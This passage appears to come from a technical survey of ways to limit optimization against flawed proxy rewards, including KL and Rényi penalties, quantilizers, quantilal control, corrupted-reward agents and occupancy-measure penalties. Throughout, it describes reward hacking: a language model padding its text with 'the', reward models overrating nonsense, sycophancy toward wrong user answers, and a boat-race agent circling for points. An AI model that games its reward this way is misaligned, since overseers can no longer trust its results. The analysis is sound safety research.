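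*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives explicit limits of this kind for rewards, and they apply equally to costs. If the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the increase is at most σ × √(2 × KL), the same limit as for normal scores. This is 0.41σ at 0.082 nats and 2.1σ at 2.3 nats. Somewhat heavier tails add a term proportional to KL.

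With tails like these, KL may even give a tighter guarantee than the quantilizer. Suppose hidden cost is exponentially distributed with mean 1. A policy 0.082 nats from b has an expected cost of at most 1.46, and a policy 2.3 nats away has an expected cost of at most 4.9. The quantilizer's general limit, which does not depend on the shape of the distribution, is 10.

A finite limit can still be far too high. The disaster's cost never exceeds a million, so all its exponential moments are finite, but at 0.082 nats the best choice of λ gives a limit of 10,000, exactly the cost of the disaster policy. Designers therefore need a good estimate of the exponential moment, and records that happen to contain no disaster would make that estimate far too low. Such records would also put the average cost at 0 instead of 1, but for a quantilizer with q = 0.1, that mistake makes the estimated limit only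 10 too low.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit gives no protection against inflated scores when scores are *heavy-tailed*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually stays above every exponential decay, however slow, which makes every exponential moment infinite. For any such base distribution with a finite average, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base.

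Their construction starts with a high threshold t and a desired gain g. It raises the total probability of scores above t to g/t, keeps their relative probabilities, and scales down everything else to make room. Scores above t now contribute at least t × g/t, or g, to the average. The divergence is roughly

(g/t) × ln(1/b's chance of exceeding t).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. An exponential tail makes the logarithm grow in proportion to t, which cancels the benefit of raising t. The table shows both cases for g = 100, and the average score rises by about 100 or more in every row.

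| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL if b's chance is 1/t² | KL if b's chance is e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 99.7 nats |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.13 nats | 99.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 nats | 100 nats |

The result carries over to language models. A reward model scores a finished text, so the construction can reweight whole texts, and a model can reproduce the new distribution one token at a time. The proof does not require the proxy's error to be independent of true utility. The result also implies that Z is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

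The effect on true utility V depends on V's own tails. If V is light-tailed, the Donsker–Varadhan limit applies to V too, so a policy very close to b has almost the same expected V as b. The proxy score rises sharply with almost no gain in V, which Kwa and colleagues call *catastrophic Goodhart*. If V has a heavy lower tail, the same construction applied to −V produces policies that are arbitrarily harmful and still arbitrarily close to b. The forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* therefore offers no guarantee when V is heavy-tailed. One commenter expects both V and the error to be extremely heavy-tailed, and thinks that unless the two are independent, nobody can predict whether the result will be catastrophic, harmless or good.

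These theorems show that bad policies exist near b, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues note that reward, KL and V might instead all grow together during training. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed target. In their toy model, a system can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme each exploit is. More extreme exploits increase KL, so to stay at the target the system must exploit less often or lower the quality of its answers. Once most of its score comes from exploits, lower quality matters less to that score.

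They tested this with a language model of about one billion parameters, using a reward model's score as the true utility. The proxy was that score plus a heavy-tailed bonus based on how many times the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the penalty during training to aim for a KL of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later it consisted largely of "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion. They point out that clipping the reward would have prevented the failure.

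### When the error is light-tailed

Kwa and colleagues also prove a favourable result. If V and the error are both light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, expected V grows without limit as β falls toward zero. Independence explains why. The factor exp(U/β) in exponential reweighting splits into exp(V/β) × exp(error/β). When the two parts are independent, V's distribution shifts exactly as it would if the designers had optimized V directly. (The tails must be lighter than exponential, as normal tails are, for Z to stay finite at every β.)

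Harder selection can stop improving V even if the error averages zero at every level of V. In the paper's counterexample, V is normal with a variance of 1. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and the error is zero otherwise. Nearly all options with very high scores therefore have a large error and a V between −1 and 1. The paper gives 0 as the limit of expected V as the score threshold rises, but a direct calculation gives 1, because options with V near 1 need the least error to reach the threshold. The counterexample works with either value, since expected V levels off in both cases.

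### Why a quantilizer can also fail to help

That counterexample conditions on the score exceeding a threshold, which amounts to quantilizing. Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed error makes this selection fail too. If the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected V falls back to its average under b as the threshold rises, because a very high score then almost always comes from an extreme error and is weak evidence about V.

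This doesn't contradict the quantilizer's guarantee, which limits hidden cost but doesn't ensure a gain in V. Suppose that under b, V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the hidden cost is independent of V, is at least 1, and exceeds any t > 1 with probability 1/t². The hidden cost then averages 2 under b, so the guarantee at q = 0.0001 allows an expected hidden cost of up to 20,000. The quantilizer's actual expected hidden cost is about 200, but its expected V is only about 0.02. Another policy with the same KL divergence, 9.2 nats, could have an arbitrarily large expected hidden cost.

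Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n, with n up to 65,536. With normal error, V rose steadily as n increased. With lognormal or Student-t error, V first rose and then fell, and in five of six cases the decline began around n = 100 or n = 1,000. With Lévy error, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, V never rose significantly above zero. Mild selection can therefore be useful even when the error is heavy-tailed, as long as the tail is not too extreme.

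### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores on random token sequences looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on 30,000 random sequences were ambiguous, with heavier tails than a normal distribution and one outlier. Starling's scores looked approximately normal on 16,000 sequences written by Llama 2 7B-chat, which is a more realistic base distribution.

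Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.2377, against a listed average of 0.3329 for Llama's own text, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that writes this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copies Llama has a divergence of

0.01 × (1,339.70 + ln 0.01) ≈ 13.35 nats.

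From the listed rewards, the gain is 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), or 0.0190. The paper gives 0.02571, which would be correct if Llama's average were *minus* 0.3329. Either gain is tiny given the divergence, which is large enough for a policy to sample only from the top 1 in 600,000 or so of Llama's responses. The KL penalty is effective against this exploit because Llama would practically never write the sequence. It restrains the one-in-a-million disaster much less, because that disaster is far more probable under its base distribution.

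These measurements suggest that the error is light-tailed too, but they don't establish it. Heavy tails in V and in the error could cancel out in the score, although Kwa and colleagues think this is unlikely. Their search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A model with a limited input length has a finite number of possible scores, so "heavy-tailed" can only describe the scores over the range that matters in practice.

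Light tails also don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall as optimization continued. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and utility are not independent, since text with a large error may have features that people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on flawed rewards has worked so far.

They are also cautious about removing the heavy tail by clipping the reward. A stock-trading agent with clipped profits would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one, so it would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

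### Penalties that respond to large ratios

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, respond to this problem by replacing KL with *Rényi divergence*. For an order s greater than 1, it is

(1/(s − 1)) × ln( Σ b(a) × (π(a)/b(a))ˢ ).

As s approaches 1, this becomes KL divergence. As s grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, which a quantilizer caps. At s = 2, it is a rescaled form of chi-squared divergence. The table applies the same budget of 2.3 nats to the one-in-a-million disaster. The last column gives the condition under which expected cost has a finite limit.

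| Divergence limited to 2.3 nats | Highest chance of disaster | Highest expected cost | What must be finite under b |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 20% | 203,000 | An exponential moment of the cost |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.3% | 3,000 | The average squared cost |
| Rényi, infinite order | 0.001% | 10 | The average cost |

The best policy under a Rényi limit of order s also resembles a quantilizer. It drops every action below some threshold and multiplies the base probability of each remaining action by its excess over the threshold raised to the power 1/(s − 1). At order 2, an action with twice the excess gets twice the multiplier. As s grows, the exponent approaches zero, so the multipliers become equal and the policy approaches a quantilizer.

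Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the rise in expected reward when the tail shrinks at least as fast as exp(−tᶿ), up to a scale factor, for some positive θ. This condition covers many heavy tails, but not power laws such as 1/t². Under the same condition, the expected reward from best-of-n grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ).

In their first experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model and judged the results with a stronger one. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each of the small reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which preserved the ranking. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off.

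In a second experiment, the trained model's token sequences went straight to the reward model, with no heavy tail added by hand. Some nonsensical sequences received very high scores. Scores from a separate reward model again rose and then fell under KL, but at orders 2 and 4 they rose and levelled off.

The comparison probably overstates the advantage of the Rényi penalties. Every run used β = 1, and for any policy, Rényi divergence is at least as large as KL. The higher-order runs therefore had a stronger penalty, and part of their advantage may come from staying closer to the reference policy.

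### Choosing which outputs experts check

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, keep the KL penalty and try to correct the proxy before optimizing against it. Experts label a small number of outputs, and the developers use the labels to revise an automated judge before training begins. Labelling typical outputs from the base model is a poor way to find rare errors, but optimization will favor the outputs where they occur.

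Their theorem limits the shortfall in the KL-penalized true objective, compared with training on the true reward, to

(1/(2β)) × coverage factor × variance of the judge's remaining error.

The variance is measured over the distribution that the experts' examples come from. The *coverage factor* is the largest probability ratio between any policy that training might produce and that distribution. The method uses this worst-case ratio to decide what to label, not to limit the final policy.

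To minimize this ratio, the developers define a set of plausible rewards near the judge's. For each output, they take the highest probability that optimizing any of these rewards would give it, then rescale these probabilities to sum to one. In practice, the resulting *envelope distribution* resembles the policy trained on the unrevised judge, with extra weight on that policy's rarer outputs.

They tested the method on clinical notes written from transcripts of doctors' appointments. The judge rewarded complete notes and overrated those with invented vital signs. Another language model, used in place of the physicians, labelled only eight notes. A third model used those labelled notes to rewrite the judge's instructions. The table shows results after 128 training updates, averaged over three runs.

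| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling base-model notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but quality barely improved on the untrained model's.

The second test used trivia questions on which the user had endorsed a wrong answer. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimizing for a judge that favoured agreement raised this to 37.7%. The error rate stayed above 33% with 256 labelled answers drawn from the base model, but was 2.1% with 256 drawn from the envelope. Labelling every possible answer took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base model. This test allowed only two answers per question and calculated the optimized policy exactly, so it shows the effect of choosing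 which answers to label without the difficulties of training.

The theory assumes that the true reward lies within a set distance of the judge's reward, but developers usually can't verify this. An error as large as the one-in-a-million disaster would exceed any modest distance. The KL penalty is still the only protection against errors that remain after the labelling.

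## Limiting optimization over many decisions

The 1/q limit on hidden cost covers a single draw from the base distribution b. An agent that trades for ten days makes at least ten decisions, so its designers have to choose whether each draw is a complete ten-day plan or a single morning's action.

Suppose q = 0.1. If the agent draws complete plans from b and picks one from the most profitable tenth, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under b. If it instead picks each day's action from that day's top tenth, each action can become ten times as likely. These factors multiply, so a ten-day sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. The KL divergences of the steps add up, so the total can reach 10 × ln 10, or about 23 nats, compared with 2.3 nats for a single choice. This is why the total mattered more than the divergence per token in the Mixtral experiment.

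Stepwise quantilizing can even amount to maximizing. Suppose the traders choose among ten equally likely actions each day for ten days, which makes ten billion possible sequences. With q = 0.1, the agent keeps only the top-ranked action each day. If it ranks actions by the highest final profit they can lead to, it follows the single most profitable sequence. An agent that quantilized the whole plan would pick at random from the best billion. Someone who reviewed the stepwise agent's trades one day at a time would see nothing strange, because the traders take each of those actions one day in ten.

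A commenter replying to Altair's question in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* considers an agent that takes the 99th-percentile action at every step. A hundred such actions in a row are not a 99th-percentile policy, and they soon lead to situations far from anything in the base distribution b. The commenter grants that this could be useful for some tasks, but the usual guarantee no longer applies.

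Designers can restore the cap of ten by selecting less strictly each day. Over ten days, q would have to be about 0.794, so the agent would discard only the worst 21% of actions each day. Over 100 days, it could discard only the worst 2.3% each day.

### Costs that add up and costs that combine

Stepwise selection is acceptable when the total hidden cost is a sum of daily costs, each day's cost depends only on that day's action, and no action changes the situation on later days. Overcharging clients might fit these conditions if each overcharge does the same damage whatever else the firm does that week. The ordinary limit then applies to each day separately. The traders' expected hidden cost is $20,000 a day, or $200,000 over ten days. With q = 0.1, the agent's is at most ten times as large, both per day ($200,000) and over the ten days ($2 million).

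The limit fails when harm comes from a combination of steps. Suppose the traders buy a large lot of a scarce metal on one day in ten, at random. A single purchase is harmless, but ten in a row corner the market and do $10 billion of hidden harm. The traders would do this in one of every ten billion ten-day periods, so their expected hidden cost is $1 per period. If buying the metal is the most profitable action every day, a stepwise quantilizer with q = 0.1 buys it every day, and its expected hidden cost is $10 billion per period. A quantilizer that picks a whole ten-day plan with the same q corners the market in at most one of every billion periods, for an expected hidden cost of at most $10 per period.

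The firm could not detect this danger from its records, because no trader has ever made ten such purchases in a row. The danger also depends on how many steps the harm requires. If purchases on two particular days were enough to cause the harm, stepwise selection could make it at most 100 times as likely.

Taylor herself showed, according to MIRI's summary of her paper, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where an agent faces one choice after another. She also analyzed the favourable case, a series of independent games in which both the scores and the hidden costs add up across games.

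The same compounding can occur even when no time passes. In *Recursive Quantilizers II* (Demski, 2020), a quantilizer selects question-answering systems, which then supply the base distribution and scoring rule for another round of quantilizing. If the original base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and q is 0.1, the upper bound on the chance of catastrophe rises tenfold with each round and reaches 100% after six. Demski suggests that each round might improve the scoring rule enough to catch catastrophes whose probability the previous round could only limit. The risk added by each round could then shrink fast enough to keep the total small, but he doesn't see how to show that it would. The faults of a badly chosen scoring rule could instead carry over into every later round.

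### Quantilal control

Kosoy adapted quantilizing to decisions that affect later ones, in two posts that GreaterWrong dates to April 2018. Her setting is a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of sequential choice, with finitely many states and actions. The current state and action determine the probability of each next state, and each state has a known reward, which is the proxy.

Each state also has an unknown, nonnegative penalty. The designers know only that the base policy's average penalty is at most k. In this average, step t has weight (1 − γ) × γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1, so early steps count more than late ones. Let d_π(s) be the share of time, weighted the same way, that policy π spends in state s (its occupancy measure), and let d_b(s) be the base policy's share.

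The worst case again puts the whole penalty in one place, the state whose share has grown by the largest factor, so the value that a policy is sure to get is

expected reward under π − k × (highest value of d_π(s)/d_b(s) over all states).

A *quantilal policy* maximizes this guaranteed value. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and k is 0.01. If the base policy spends 0.1% of its time in some state and the agent spends 5% of its time there, the ratio is 50, so the guaranteed value is at least 0.5 below the expected reward.

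This is the formula for the ordinary quantilizer with states in place of actions, but the solution is usually not a top fraction of the states, because the agent can reach only the mixtures of states that its movements allow. For example, a delivery robot can't divide its time between the depot and its customers' doors without spending some of it on the road.

Quantilal control's guarantee covers the cornered metal market only if the state includes the number of purchases in a row. The traders then almost never reach the state "market cornered". A policy that reaches it every time makes it about ten billion times as common, so the formula subtracts about ten billion times k. If the state records only the day's prices, no penalty on states can represent the harm.

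#### Why the agent needs no memory

Kosoy proved that the best policy can always be *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the time and the current state, not on the earlier history. Any policy with a memory can be replaced by a Markov policy that, in each state at each time, takes each action as often as the original does on average when it is in that state at that time. Both policies start in the same way, so they have the same chance of being in each state at step one, and therefore at every later step. The reward and the worst-case penalty depend only on those chances, so the guaranteed value is the same.

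With the weights above, the agent can ignore the time as well. For each state, the designers average the old policy's action probabilities over all its visits to that state, giving early visits more weight. The resulting *stationary* policy spends the same share of its time in each state as the old one.

Quantilal policies can be stationary, as ordinary optimal policies can. But unlike ordinary optimal policies, they may need to randomize, and they depend on the agent's starting state because it affects how much time the base policy spends in other states.

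The guarantee doesn't weaken without limit over long periods. Copying the base policy gives a ratio of 1 in every state it visits, so the best guaranteed value is never below the base policy's expected reward minus k. If the base policy is stationary, the guaranteed value also approaches a finite limit as γ approaches 1, where the agent weights distant steps almost as heavily as near ones.

#### The algorithm

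Kosoy's second post finds an exact quantilal policy with a *linear program*, a type of problem in which both the goal and the constraints are linear. The unknowns are the guaranteed value v and, for every state s and action a, the share of time x(s, a) that the agent spends in s taking a. The program makes v as large as possible, subject to these conditions:

- every x(s, a) is at least zero, and together they add up to one;
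- the time spent in each state matches the rate at which the agent starts there or arrives from other states;
- x(s, a) is zero in every state that the base policy never visits;
- for every other state s, v is at most the expected reward minus k × (total time in s)/d_b(s).

The last condition makes v account for the worst placement of the penalty. In each state s, the policy then takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the total time spent in s. Computers can solve linear programs in *polynomial time*, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Quantilizing in this setting is therefore not fundamentally harder than maximizing.

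But the size of the problem includes the number of states, which grows quickly with the detail the designers need. Describing a market with forty yes-or-no facts takes about a trillion states. The algorithm also requires the exact probability of every transition and the share of time the base policy spends in every state. Kosoy planned to extend the theory to agents that learn about their environment while acting in it.

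### Picking a state when some rewards are false

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt and colleagues assume that the number of corrupt states is limited, and they do not use human behaviour. A state is *corrupt* if the reward it reports differs from the true one. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

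Everitt and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the gap between the true reward an agent gets and the most it could have got if it had known the true rewards. They prove that, without any assumption about the corruption, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof uses the fact that any world with rewards between 0 and 1 has a mirror world where a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and every reported reward stays the same. An agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so its average true reward across them is always 0.5 per step.

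Their main guarantee therefore needs several assumptions:

- at most a fraction f of the states are corrupt;
- the agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay in any state;
- for every level δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

The last one means, for instance, that at least half the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more. The agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

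At least a fraction 1 − δ of all states have a true reward of δ or more, so the agent ends in a corrupt state with a probability of at most f/(1 − δ). Otherwise it gets at least δ per step. Its expected true reward per step is therefore at least δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ)), which is highest when δ = 1 − √f. This gives

average regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √f)².

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, δ is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06. This bound rises to 0.19 if 1% of states are corrupt and 0.53 if 10% are. Under the same assumptions, regret can be close to 1 both for an agent that maximizes reported reward and for one that treats the reports as evidence and maximizes its estimate of the true reward.

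The agent chooses only once, so the risk does not compound over repeated choices, but a bad choice is permanent. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent could settle in one of them in about 3% of runs. The search beforehand is also risky because the agent enters every state at least once. The theorem still holds because the agent can always leave a state during the search and cannot lose more than 1 in reward per step, but neither condition would hold in a market crash.

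Picking states at random also differs from picking actions at random. Suppose 99 of 100 actions lead to a corrupt state that reports 1, and the other leads to an honest state that reports slightly less. An agent that picks actions at random reaches the corrupt state 99% of the time, while the quantilizing agent picks each state half the time.

#### When the agent can't stay put

In many tasks, an agent can't earn reward by standing still, so it has to pick a policy. Picking at random from the highest-scoring policies gives little protection, because if the robot can reach the shower by hundreds of routes, most of those policies may just be different ways of getting there.

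Everitt and colleagues avoid this by having the policies get their reward from different states. They divide the rewarding states into groups that don't overlap and assign each group a policy that earns a reward of at least δ from it, spread evenly across its states. The agent picks one of these states at random and follows the policy for its group, so it is more likely to use the policy of a larger group. With 200 states and 10 of them corrupt, as in the earlier example, the regret is at most 1 − δ × 190/200.

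Having to move between states weakens this limit by reducing δ. A robot that circles through four rooms, two of which report a reward of 1, earns an average of only 0.5 per step. With δ = 0.5, the limit on regret is 0.525, compared with 0.145 for the agent that could stay put. Everitt and colleagues present this general agent only as a theoretical one, because it has to estimate the value of every stationary policy. With 100 states and four actions, there are about 10⁶⁰ such policies, even counting only deterministic ones.

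They are more hopeful about the CoastRunners boat race, in which circling scored only about 20% more than winning. They speculate that a quantilizing agent could give up about 20% of its reported reward and pick from a wide range of winning policies.

### Whole plans or single steps

For most tasks, the designers can't list every state, so they have to draw samples from b. The amount of sampling required can then determine whether they quantilize whole plans or single steps. Suppose the traders' daily profits are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $1 million. The table shows how much each method adds to their average profit over ten days if the agent draws until a sample clears a fixed threshold.

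| Selection | Highest ratio for a ten-day sequence | Total KL (nats) | Added profit | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan, q = 0.1 | 10 | 2.3 | $5.5 million | 10 ten-day plans |
| Each day, q = 0.794 | 10 | 2.3 | $3.6 million | 13 one-day plans |
| Each day, q = 0.1 | 10 billion | 23 | $17.5 million | 100 one-day plans |
| Whole plan, q = 1 in 26 million | 26 million | 17 | $17.5 million | 26 million ten-day plans |

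With the same cap of ten, choosing a whole plan adds about 50% more profit than choosing day by day. This follows from Taylor's result that no rule gets more proxy utility than quantilization under a given cap. But an agent choosing whole plans would need 26 million draws to match the $17.5 million that the stepwise agent adds with 100 draws. That would raise the cap to 26 million, which is far too high to protect against a rare disaster.

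Whole plans have other drawbacks. A list of orders fixed on the first day can't respond to news that arrives on the third day, so each plan has to be a rule for reacting to events. The program must also forecast each plan's outcome before carrying out any of it, and errors in the forecast become errors in the proxy.

A compromise is to choose in blocks. Two five-day plans, each with q = 0.1, have a combined cap of 100 and take about 20 draws. The blocks need to be long enough to contain the combinations of actions that could do serious harm, and the designers may not know which combinations those are.

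## Measuring distance by states visited instead of actions taken

An insulin pump can stay close to a trusted controller's behaviour in every dose and still harm the patient. Suppose the trusted controller's doses are normally distributed around 1 unit, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a new policy's doses have the same spread but average 0.95 units. The KL divergence is only 0.125 nats per step. But if each shortfall leaves blood glucose 2 mg/dL higher and nothing corrects it, glucose is 200 mg/dL higher after 100 steps. A penalty on the average divergence per step measures how much the two policies' doses would differ in the same state, but not how often each policy brings the patient into that state.

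*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates the problem with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward prioritizes the cost of insulin, while the true reward measures the patient's health risk. One policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

They therefore measure distance with the occupancy measure, which Kosoy's quantilal control applies to states, and extend it to pairs of a state and an action:

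d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × (chance that the agent is in s and takes a at step t), summed over all steps t.

These shares add up to one. A policy's average reward is the sum of d_π(s, a) × reward(s, a) over all states and actions, so two policies with the same occupancy measure get the same average reward under any reward function.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues give an exact meaning to the idea that a proxy tracks the goal in familiar behaviour. A proxy U is *r-correlated* with the true reward V if r is positive and

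r = average under b of [(U − mean of U)/σ_U] × [(V − mean of V)/σ_V].

The means and the standard deviations σ_U and σ_V are also taken over the states and actions the base policy visits. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

In the paper's traffic simulator, a few automated cars share a road with human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true goal is short commutes. The two are correlated in ordinary driving. However, an agent that maximizes average speed parks on the on-ramp and blocks the cars behind it. Highway traffic then never has to slow down for merging cars, but the people stuck on the ramp never finish their commutes.

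The definition allows U and V to differ by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches. It also covers learned rewards. If a reward model's average squared error under b is at most 10% of V's variance, then r is at least 0.9.

### The guarantee and the penalty it implies

Their Theorem 5.1 applies to every policy π that visits only state–action pairs that b also visits:

(gain in V)/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in U)/σ_U − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

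Both gains are relative to the base policy. The last term contains the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of d_π(s, a)/d_b(s, a) − 1 over the pairs that π visits.

To prove this, let u and v be the two rewards, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under b. The difference u − r × v then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from b to π changes the average of that difference by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any further gain in u must come from r × v.

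With r = 0.8, √(1 − r²) is 0.6. A policy with a χ² of 1 that raises U by 0.9 standard deviations must raise V by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² increases to 4 and U's gain grows only to 1.1, the lower bound on V's gain becomes (1.1 − 1.2)/0.8, or −0.125, so the policy could lower V by as much as 0.125 standard deviations.

Designers who want the best guarantee should therefore maximize

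expected U − λ × √χ², where λ = σ_U × √(1 − r²).

The weight λ is 0.87σ_U at r = 0.5 and 0.44σ_U at r = 0.9. Copying b gives no gain and no penalty, so a policy that exactly maximizes this objective cannot get less true reward than b, though it may not get more. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy improves both U and V, but no policy has a guarantee above zero.

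The proof yields chi-squared divergence, which also suits the purpose because it grows with the probability ratio instead of the ratio's logarithm. The earlier policy that raised the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to 1% has a χ² of about 100, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a χ² of at most 9. KL divergence ranks the two policies in the opposite order.

### Why penalties on actions have no such guarantee

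Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions gives a bound of this kind. Their result covers every *f-divergence* (a family that includes KL and chi-squared) averaged over the agent's steps and scaled by any increasing function.

The proof uses a task with four states. U and V are equal in two of them, both +1 in one and both −1 in the other, and an agent that starts in either state stays there. U and V have opposite signs in the other two states. V is +1 in the "good" state and −1 in the "bad" one, and the agent can move from good to bad but not back. In an example with r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the base policy has a 1% chance of leaving the good state at each step, and it spends 12.5% of its time in the good state and 12.5% in the bad state.

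If a new policy leaves with a probability of 2%, its time in the bad state rises to 16.7%, so U rises by 0.083 and V falls by the same amount. The KL divergence between the actions averages only about 0.0003 nats per step, so the penalty weight would have to be above about 250 to outweigh the gain in U. If γ = 0.999 and the probability of leaving rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the harm is the same but the required weight is ten times as large, so no fixed weight is enough for every task.

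Measured over states, the first change has a χ² of about 0.028. The penalty from Theorem 5.1 is then 0.14, which is more than the gain in U, so the agent has no reason to make the change.

The failure comes from averaging over steps. The total KL divergence between actions, discounted like the rewards, is at least as large as the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. Limiting the total therefore restricts which states the agent visits, but every harmless difference in behaviour also increases the total.

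### Estimating the distance

In a large task, nobody can calculate how often a policy visits each state. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a *discriminator*, a network that classifies state–action pairs by which policy produced them. Suppose the agent visits a pair five times as often as the base policy does. In a mix with equal amounts of data from each policy, five of every six examples of that pair come from the agent. These odds, 5 to 1, are the ratio used in the formula.

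Their algorithm, *Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization* (ORPO), repeats these steps:

1. Run the agent and the base policy, and record what each one visits.
2. Train the discriminator on the two sets of records.
3. Estimate χ² by averaging (ratio − 1) over the agent's records.
4. Subtract (λ/√χ²) × (ratio − 1) from the proxy reward for each record.
5. Update the agent on the adjusted rewards with PPO.

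Small errors in the network's output become large errors in the ratio. The researchers therefore capped the penalty on any one record and dropped the most extreme 1% at each end when they estimated χ². Without the cap, training broke down with numerical errors. But a state that has reached the cap gets the same penalty as one ten times rarer under b, which weakens the protection against the rarest states.

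### Results in five tasks

Besides the glucose and traffic tasks, the experiments included three others. One was setting lockdown policy in a simulated pandemic, where the proxy leaves out political downsides. Another was a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes but gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. The last was language-model training, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table shows median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty weight for each method.

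| Method | Glucose (×10³) | Traffic (×10³) | Pandemic | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL, state–action occupancy | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 | 6.86 | – |
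| Chi-squared, state–action occupancy | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 | 9.17 | – |
| Trained on true reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 | 8.54 | – |

Penalizing states visited instead of actions taken succeeded most clearly in glucose control. Action penalties left the agent slightly worse than the base policy, while the chi-squared occupancy penalty closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. Nearly all of the improvement came from using occupancy, since KL did almost as well as chi-squared when both used it. The choice of divergence mattered more in the tomato task.

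The penalties differed little in the traffic task, because every one in the table prevented the blocked ramp and shortened commutes. A chi-squared penalty on states alone scored −2.18, worse than either penalty on actions. In the pandemic task, policies trained with penalties on actions scored about the same as the base policy. The best occupancy penalty, KL on states alone, reached −10.24, still far below the −2.65 from training on the true reward.

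In ordinary language-model training, the two kinds of distance are the same. The state is the prompt, which comes from a dataset, and the response is the agent's only action, so the agent cannot affect which states it visits. Only the choice of divergence matters, and chi-squared did slightly better than KL and varied less between runs. A judge model preferred the chi-squared models' responses to the base model's 52% to 54% of the time across all five runs. With KL the range was 12% to 54%, because one run ended in reward hacking.

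These scores are optimistic for every method, because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalty weight. In glucose control, raising the weight on state–action chi-squared from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered the score from about −48 to −113, well below the base policy's score. In theory, a larger penalty should bring the agent closer to the base policy, so the drop looks like a training failure rather than a flaw in the objective.

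### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the correlation assumption but work out the exact worst case. Their agent maximizes its reward under the most harmful V whose correlation with U is r. If g is the gain in U in standard deviations, the guaranteed gain in V, also in standard deviations, is

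r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

Subtracting g² removes the part of the shift that the gain in U already accounts for. In the example with r = 0.8, g = 0.9 and χ² = 1, the guarantee rises from 0.375 to about 0.46.

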